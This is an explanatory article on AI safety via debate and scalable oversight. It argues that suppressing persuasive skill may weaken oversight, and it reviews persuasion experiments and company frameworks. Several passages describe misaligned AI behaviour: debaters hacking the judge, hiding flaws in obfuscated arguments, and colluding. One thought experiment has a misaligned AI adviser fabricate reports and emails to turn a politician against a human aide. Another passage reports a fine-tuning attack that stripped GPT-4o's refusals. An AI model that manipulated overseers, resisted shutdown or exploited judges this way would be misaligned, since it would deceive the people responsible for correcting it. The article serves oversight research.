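# AI safety via debate and the case against suppressing persuasive argument in AI models

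## How does AI safety via debate work, and where does persuasion come in?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI models that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, before any model could debate in words. They tested it with software agents that revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a large language model at Google DeepMind on written debates about mathematics problems.

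Debate needs models that can make a strong case to a judge who cannot fully check it. Many people would rather AI models did not have this skill. Developers worry about manipulation, and a model that argues weakly looks safer than one that argues well. Whether it is safer depends partly on what supervisors planned to use its arguments for.

### Supervising a better-informed model

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognize success in others that they can't perform, such as making a robot do a backflip. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where an answer may have a flaw too subtle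 for a person to notice.

If the people giving feedback on such tasks cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their scores produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. These tasks are fairly ordinary. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of very long documents, records of what a coding agent did, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gives a more ambitious example, in which a model lists molecules that might treat a new disease, but the list is close to useless if nobody has grounds for trusting it.

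Scalable oversight means methods by which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add that the supervision should stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. Debate is one of several proposed methods. It assumes that a judge who could never have found the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once a capable opponent has pointed it out.

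### One debate, from question to reward

In the debate game, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge reads everything and names a winner. Only the winner gets a reward, so each debater does best by maximizing its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. This alone tells the judge little, since there may be a better place the judge hasn't considered. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of this and now favours Alaska again. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater concludes that no further statement would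 change the judge's mind, and resigns.

The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because a debater may be about to supply a fact the judge lacks. In the example, the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and just as sure of Alaska one statement later. Alice also cannot change her answer partway through. If she drops Alaska for Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The debaters leave out nearly everything one could say about the two places, such as Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer. They follow a single line of argument, and each has good reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point. The debate can therefore stay short enough for a person to read even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

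It also makes the result depend on how well the debaters argue. Suppose an expedited passport actually takes two months, so Bob's reply is false. The judge's only protection is Alice, who has to know that the reply is false and explain clearly why that settles the matter. If she knows it but explains it badly, the traveller will still book the trip to Bali.

In training, the judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge model for a verdict eight times on each debate. If six of the eight votes go to the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent receives 0.25. One model plays both roles, and training pushes it towards whatever earned more reward in each. The method is attractive because the reward doesn't require an answer key, which nobody has for the tasks that matter. But because the reward depends only on the verdict, a model can also earn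 it by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) suggest that an advanced system might learn to exploit the prior beliefs and biases of human judges.

The 2018 debate design lets each debater choose its answer, even the same one as its opponent, so no rule forces either to lie. Most experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, because the researchers want to see which side wins. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this pressures a model on the wrong side to present the most compelling evidence it can find for a falsehood. The pressure is meant to bring out the strongest arguments on the question. Kenton and colleagues use a generator, which proposes a solution, and a critic, which argues that the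 solution is wrong. The critic's score is the share of the votes that the generator fails to get, so when the solution is correct, the critic can score only by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong.

The judge has also become more active since 2018. Irving told Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that the original design, in which the person stays silent until the end, was wrong, because people need to ask questions and say what they currently think in case they have misunderstood. The human judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues did this by speaking in every round and reporting how probable they thought each answer was. They could also add another round, which slightly lowered their own score.

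### Debating to answer and debating to train

People use the word "debate" for two applications of this game. In one, somebody runs a debate about a particular question and acts on the verdict. In the other, a developer runs many debates during training, and the rewards shape a model that will later answer questions by itself. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes using debate to catch a model's false statements at the time of use from using it as a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy.

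Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the debaters can stop once they have stated their answers, because a model that expects an opponent to expose a bad answer should have learned to start with a good one. Most experiments, however, have tested debate at answer time, with models that were not trained to debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call their own such tests a proxy, because the theory predicts accurate supervision only after training is complete. A model instructed to debate may argue quite differently from one that has been rewarded for winning debates throughout training.

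Debate at answer time needs persuasive skill in the model people are using, while debate as training needs it in the model being trained, where the skill is part of the argument for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting a debate-trained model to do AI research inside a company. The first of its four claims is that the model has become good at the debate game. The sketch also requires evidence that the model is not holding back strong counterarguments it would prefer people not to learn. On this view, a weak debater's honest record would be little evidence, because nobody would know what a better opponent might have exposed.

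### One speaker instead of two

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol, which they meant as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, where one person has to score the statements of one expert whose honesty is unknown.

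*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position. The chatbot is presumably right more than half the time, though. Most of the AI persuasion that worries people also involves one fluent speaker and nobody to object.

Consultancy, however, is an easy protocol to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that when debate beats it, this only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer instead, a judge who believes whatever it says will score very well without supervising anything, because current models mostly choose correctly on questions they can handle. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of consultancy in 2024 and added a third comparison, in which the judge answers without help. That baseline is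 harder to beat, and it tests whether the arguing helped, which is more useful to know.

### Three things called persuasion

In this literature, "persuasion" can mean that a model won the judge's verdict, that it explained true evidence well, or that it bypassed someone's judgement through manipulation. Much disagreement about whether persuasive models are dangerous arises because people switch between these meanings.

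*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's persuasiveness by how often judges pick the side it argues for, whether or not that side is true. To keep either of the two debating models from benefiting from an easier side, the researchers have each one defend both answers, then average the results. Because this method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, a developer could measure persuasiveness, and train models for it, on questions whose answers nobody knows.

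Persuasiveness by itself says nothing about truth. For that one needs the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for a true claim than when it argues for a false one. Khan and colleagues calculate it with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each model gets one rating for debates in which it defended the correct answer and another for debates in which it defended the wrong one, and the truth advantage is the first minus the second. If a model debates a copy of itself and its truth advantage is $T$ points, their formula implies that the judge picks the true answer with probability

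$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-T/400}}$$

The judge is right 50% of the time when $T$ is 0, 64% when it is 100 and 76% when it is 200. The expression doesn't include the model's overall rating, so if a model gets better at winning for true and false answers by the same number of points, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. The judge becomes more accurate when the gap widens. Only experiments can settle whether it widens as models become more persuasive, and Khan and colleagues found that it did in their debates over short stories.

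The same idea works with a single speaker. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge who believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. They score the difference as log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so the model gets a slightly higher reward for honesty than for lying. But the judge still thinks the lie is more likely to be true than false.

The other two senses, rational persuasion and manipulation, concern how a model wins the judge's vote. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting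 information. In the holiday debate, Alice could win by stating clearly when the passport will arrive. She could also win by playing on the traveller's fear of long flights or by burying Bob's point about expedited service under irrelevant detail, and the judge's vote wouldn't show which method she had used.

Real arguments often mix rational persuasion with manipulation, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) allows for acts that contain elements of both. It also notes that rational persuasion can do harm when the audience lacks important information. This is a problem for debate, because the judge lacks information by design. A debater arguing for the false side may mislead the judge by quoting selectively, even if every quote is genuine.

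Debate rewards debaters for winning the verdict, and its designers hope this will lead them to explain true evidence well. Irving and colleagues wanted "convincing" to mean bringing out subtle arguments and counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship, and they suggested telling judges to punish any misleading move that the other side exposes. Bowman requires debaters to back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code that runs. A judge who has not seen enough evidence should stay at 50–50, even if one side plainly argued better.

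"AI safety via debate" (2018) concedes that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. It considers softening the incentive by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. But nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it, and two models with a shared reward could agree on lies that fit together, so the proposal keeps the debaters in competition. In an interview, Filan asked Irving whether it was risky to let debaters learn a lot about the person judging them. Irving said he would not feel very safe if his only protection from a strong, malicious debater was its poor understanding of people. He wanted the safety to come from a game in which honest play wins.

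A developer who is less sure that honesty is the winning strategy in debate may prefer to make the model less persuasive, a protection Irving distrusted. But the skill that would let Bob argue convincingly for a false claim about passports may be much the same skill Alice needs to expose it. Suppressing that skill could therefore weaken oversight that depends on models arguing well.

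## Why would a developer limit persuasion, and what forms can limits take?

Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of arguments that convince them. Some people who would limit persuasion object to how this reward shapes a model during training. Others worry about who might use a persuasive model, or about what goals the model might have.

### Persuading is easier to train than explaining

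In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas to argue that training a model to persuade is much easier than training it to explain things correctly. To train a persuader, a developer only has to ask people whether the model changed their minds. Barnes estimates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who earn $20 an hour. To train a good explainer, the developer needs experts to check each explanation, because ordinary labellers can report that an argument convinced them but not whether it should have. A reader commented under the essay that the gap is probably widest in philosophy, where there is no settled account of what makes an explanation correct.

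A developer can end up with a manipulative model even if nobody wants one. If a company trains its models on customers' ratings and does little else, Barnes expects them to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. Irving and colleagues responded to much the same weakness by adding an opposing model. One remedy Barnes lists is to avoid building anything too good at persuasion.

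She was thinking mostly about society at large. Persuasive AI could help ideologies spread and keep their followers, which in the worst case could lead to stable authoritarianism or to groups that cannot cooperate. She imagined a system so convincing that half the people who talked to it would trust it over other sources for days, even after a warning that it might be lying. She gave a 15% chance that such a system would be possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods. She called her numbers "very made-up" and thought the whole threat might be a tenth as large as the threat from more standard alignment failures.

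Barnes also gave reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among others trying to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should still work, and political canvassing seemed to have small effects. The easiest training signal to collect is also poor, because what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later.

Later experiments have weakened some of these doubts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. A developer can therefore no longer assume that skilled humans set the upper limit on persuasion, though this doesn't mean people are easy to control.

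### A model that talks its overseers round

Barnes wrote a good deal about governments and companies that might use persuasive AI. A later argument concerns a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Such a model has a reason to talk its overseers out of retraining it or shutting it down, and it is more likely to succeed if it is persuasive.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI adviser has an excellent record. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tries to get the politician to stop trusting a longtime human adviser by saying that this person is secretly undermining the office. An AI-fabricated think tank report seems to confirm the claim, and angry emails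 arrive, some from made-up constituents. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI offers only the weakest counterarguments. The politician never thinks to check the lie because it looks like the AI's earlier good advice.

Very little of this depends on eloquence, and the essay argues that it is a mistake to picture a salesman making a pitch. Trusting the AI would usually work out well, and people who kept double-checking it would fall behind people who didn't. The AI might not need to lie much, since it could highlight some evidence and ignore other evidence. If that is right, making the model worse at rhetoric would remove only part of its influence, because it would still have its track record and its control over what the politician reads.

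The author thinks a second AI might expose the first, but only if it wanted to and somebody had put it in a position to do so. The two systems might collude instead. Even if they argued in front of the politician, he or she might give up on finding out who was right, or might pick one AI and trust it. The author says that debate is "not a foolproof solution". Yet the author's first proposed remedy is to position AIs with conflicting goals so that they catch each other's lies and report them convincingly to humans, which an AI that argued badly could not do.

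The example is a thought experiment about AI far more capable than today's, and it assumes training failed to give the AI the right goals. It gives a reason to worry about persuasive models in general, but it doesn't show that less persuasive models would be safe.

### Do persuasive models say more false things?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest test so far of what makes a chatbot persuasive and what happens to its accuracy. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between participants who had these conversations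 and a control group who did not. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, while a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the individual user added less than half a point on average.

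Researchers trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Limits that large companies put on their own models would therefore not stop outsiders from building persuasive ones.

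The team then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but several of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| What the researchers changed or compared | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
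| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average across models | 78% to 62% for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| Llama models trained to imitate successful conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Tenfold increase in scale, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher in larger models |
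| Instruction to Llama 3.1 405B to make facts up | No clear change | −2.5 points |

The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the conditions they tested. This is a strong reason for developers to be cautious about rewarding persuasion in a product that millions of people use.

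However, the study doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Instructing the models to make facts up lowered accuracy without making them more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims in a conversation, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may eventually run out of ones it can state reliably. Larger models given the same later training were also both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the methods developers use to increase persuasion, not from persuasion itself.

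These conversations also had a single speaker so, as in consultancy, nobody was there to point out wrong claims. The participants were not trying to reach a correct verdict on a factual question either. We can learn a lot from the experiments about a chatbot that campaigns for a cause, but much less about a debater facing a capable opponent.

### Three kinds of limit

A developer who accepts any of these arguments could limit persuasion by changing what the model agrees to do, what training rewards, or what the model can do. Barnes's essay includes a proposal of each kind.

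A behavioural limit is a rule or training that makes a model decline to persuade in certain cases without removing its ability to do so. For example, a model might refuse to write a recruitment message for a terrorist group. Barnes wanted companies to prohibit persuasive or manipulative uses of their products. It is hard to decide which uses count, because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) argues, there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Most actual rules of this kind name topics, such as terrorism, and uses, such as election campaigning, which are easier to recognize.

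A developer could also put less training pressure on the model to persuade. Barnes gives the example of not fine-tuning on naive customer feedback, and a developer could also avoid using a reward model like the one in the political study. The model would still learn a good deal about arguing from the human writing in its training data. It may also be hard to tell whether the pressure has fallen. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o were presumably the same size, yet they differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, and outsiders can't see which change in training was responsible. To reduce this pressure, a company would have to keep measuring how persuasive its models were.

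Capability removal means trying to make a model unable to persuade well. A developer might leave sales scripts and campaign speeches out of the training data, or try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a skill. Barnes's version is to avoid building anything too competent at persuasion. She thought this would be hard because everyone was so excited about building powerful AI, and she was keener on tools that could distinguish manipulative systems from informative ones.

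The political study suggests another problem with removing persuasive ability. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that an instruction to use facts worked best. If much of a model's persuasive power is its ability to produce relevant facts quickly, a developer could not remove that power and still have a good research assistant or debater.

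### Testing whether models decline

Behavioural limits are the easiest kind to test from outside, because a tester can see whether the model makes the argument. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which records whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The researchers could therefore include topics on which trying to persuade real people would be unethical.

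In each test, a model is told to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and also judges whether each reply is an attempt at persuasion. Its judgments matched the majority view of human labellers 84% of the time. The tests cover 600 topics, with 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless facts and opinions. The others are controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and acts that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as murder and human trafficking.

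Every model argued for the harmless statements, but the models differed widely on the plainly harmful ones. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of those cases. GPT-4o tried on 59 of the 100 topics, but refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to argue for one.

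The researchers then used a fine-tuning attack to strip the safeguards from GPT-4o. Its refusal rate, which had ranged from 9% to 39% depending on the type of harm, fell to at most 2%. Behavioural limits usually have this weakness because they leave the ability in place, so someone who defeats the refusal can use all of it.

A developer would have trouble enforcing a rule that a model should argue only moderately hard. Checking whether the model argued at all is much easier. The researchers told models to persuade with varying degrees of strength and asked an evaluator model to rate each attempt's strength. The evaluator could usually tell an attempt from a non-attempt, but on a 100-step scale it did no better than chance.

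*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported on three newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful acts. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%. The original prompt described the exercise as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. With both lines removed, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the harmful topics. Its rate of persuasion attempts fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers let it reason for longer, while the other two models stayed near zero either way.

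Developers can make a behavioural limit work on the topics they choose, at least against ordinary requests, without making the model generally unwilling to argue. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, so a debater assigned an unpopular answer could usually still argue for it.

### What company and EU rules cover

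The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying and investigations of misuse.

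One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended it, saying that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release and harder to define than help with a biological weapon.

OpenAI returned to persuasion under a narrower name, harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety measures under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers systemic risks from the most capable models. Harmful manipulation, one of four such risks in the framework, is defined as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference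 as examples. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

Google has gone further towards a capability threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without added protections. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described this level as exploratory. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, describes the danger as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. If a model reached the threshold, Google would respond with measures such as safety training, monitoring and tighter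 security around the model's weights, but it does not commit to making the model less able to argue.

Both companies are therefore mainly concerned with people who use a model to manipulate the public. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, so its threshold isn't designed for a model that manipulates its own overseers. For misaligned models, it tracks stealth and situational awareness instead. Google also requires the safety training and monitoring only when it releases a model outside the company, not for internal use or further development. Under these rules, it could train a highly persuasive debater and use it internally to supervise other models, as long as it kept the weights secure.

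## Why should the honest debater be expected to win?

Rewarding a model for winning arguments will make it more honest only if honest arguments tend to win. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that telling a lie in a debate is harder than refuting one. They did not assume this holds for every question or judge, and wanted experiments to find out where it does.

"AI safety via debate" describes a game in which two people debate whether a photo shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photo. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice truthfully says that the photo shows a cat, and that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie, which has to fit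 his earlier ones and any pixel Alice might reveal. Alice only needs to find one place where his story doesn't match the photo. The researchers played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie when both sides knew how to play.

### What a second adviser adds

Irving and colleagues also made a more general argument from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a computer program whose running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

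Without help, such a program can solve the problems in a class called P. With one adviser, who may be brilliant but untrustworthy, it can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, the adviser can fill in a very large sudoku, and the program can check the rows, columns and boxes. But if the adviser claims that the sudoku has no solution, the program has no obvious way to check.

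With two advisers who argue against each other and play perfectly, the program can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and as much time as it liked. They include everything in NP, and also questions such as who would win a game of Go with a limit on turns if both players made the best possible moves. The result follows from the fact that every PSPACE problem can take the form

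$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, the $x$'s are the debaters' statements, and $H$ is the program's verdict, yes or no. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the program's verdict is yes. The debater defending the correct answer, Alice if it is yes and Bob if it is no, therefore has a winning response to anything the other might say.

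In Irving and colleagues' theoretical result, the honest side wins, but only if it finds the best move every time, which may take more computing power than anyone will ever have. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. Their judge is also a program, so a debater can't charm it or wear it down.

### A false total and ten halvings

Irving and colleagues show how a debate could settle how many primes are below some huge number. The same method works for a simple sum. Suppose Alice has to report the total of 1,024 expense receipts. They come to $50,000, but she claims $50,600, and the judge has time to check only one.

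The rules require Alice to give a subtotal for each half of the receipts, and the subtotals must add up to her total. Two true subtotals would add up to $50,000, so at least one of hers has to be false. Say she correctly gives $24,000 for the first 512 receipts but gives $26,600 for the others, which really come to $26,000. Bob names the second half. Alice must now divide her $26,600 between two groups of 256 receipts, and again at least one subtotal has to be false. Bob names a false one, and they continue with 128 receipts, then 64, and so on.

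After ten halvings, a single receipt is left. Alice has to claim, for instance, that receipt 813 is for $790, when it is for $190. The judge looks at it, and Alice loses. The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt. If Alice's total had been correct, all her subtotals would have been true and the last receipt would have matched her claim, whichever halves Bob picked.

Bob only ever says "first half" or "second half", so he could win by pointing. He does need to know the true subtotals, so he must have added up the receipts himself. He also needs rules that force Alice to keep answering, and a judge who looks where he points. If Bob wrote beautifully but hadn't done the sums, he would have to guess, and if only one receipt were misstated, he would find it in one debate out of 1,024.

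This way of arguing is very general. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debates in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single wrong step. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge has to read just 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three show whether it is right. They prove that for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a similarly tiny part of the transcript. However, they assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the wrong step.

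### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The experiment in the 2018 paper also used no words. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. Two software debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels of the stroke to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

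| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's win rate when the liar need not commit to a digit | Honest side's win rate when both commit to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could switch which one it was aiming for during the game. Committing took away this freedom. It also made the judge's task easier, because the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten. However, the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits and counted the game as a loss for the honest side if any of them fooled the judge.

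Both debaters chose each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations and testing them on the judge itself, without having learned to play. This let the liar study the judge's weaknesses in detail, yet the honest debater still won most games. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 4, for example, was easy to pass off as a 9. "AI safety via debate" suggests this happened because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The best proof that a digit isn't a 9 may be a blank spot where a 9 would have ink, which the honest debater couldn't show.

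### Making the judge look at the flaw

People who debate in ordinary language have many more ways to avoid a question. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debates between people about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the conversation back to their best points.

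The researchers changed the rules rather than looking for more eloquent honest debaters. Each side had to make a few short claims, and the debate then moved on to one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by deciding later what they had meant. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack. If it commits to the details, the honest debater can attack the flaw, and if it improvises, its answers will contradict each other. Copying an AI model is easy, but the human debaters could only approximate this, for example by playing in teams of two.

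### When nobody can find the flaw

These rules still depend on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Suppose Bob knows from a bank statement that the receipts come to $50,000, but he can't add up the separate halves. He knows that Alice is lying, but when she gives her subtotals, he can only say that one of them must be wrong.

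Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have prime factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But to say which, it would need to find a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on factoring such numbers being practically impossible.

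The judge can't simply believe a debater who says that a long argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct one. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

The team constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To defend an answer, the debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process for each new claim until they are either defending something true or have collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything. An honest debater's arguments could be just as long. In two examples, less than half of the honest argument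 already took around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust only arguments in which someone checking steps at random would find any flaw. Such an argument has to be fairly short, or so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed many important decisions can't be justified this way. Better explanation might sometimes help, if the honest debater could convince the judge that a flaw in its argument would have been easy to find. But it may often know this only from experience that it can't put into words.

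One way around the problem is to have Alice write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater then needs only slightly more computing power than it would take to solve the task directly, and has the advantage even over a liar with unlimited computing power. But a model that had written a large program would have to explain how and why every piece of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the reasoning that people can check may be impossibly long even when the model's own version is short.

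### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Each stage tests Bob's previous estimate against his new ones, and the last round tests it against the judge's answer. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she got its direction right, and loses points if she got it wrong.

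Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing by attacking his estimates. The rest of her reward depends on whether Bob's estimate of the whole claim agreed with her answer at the start, so her best strategy is to answer correctly.

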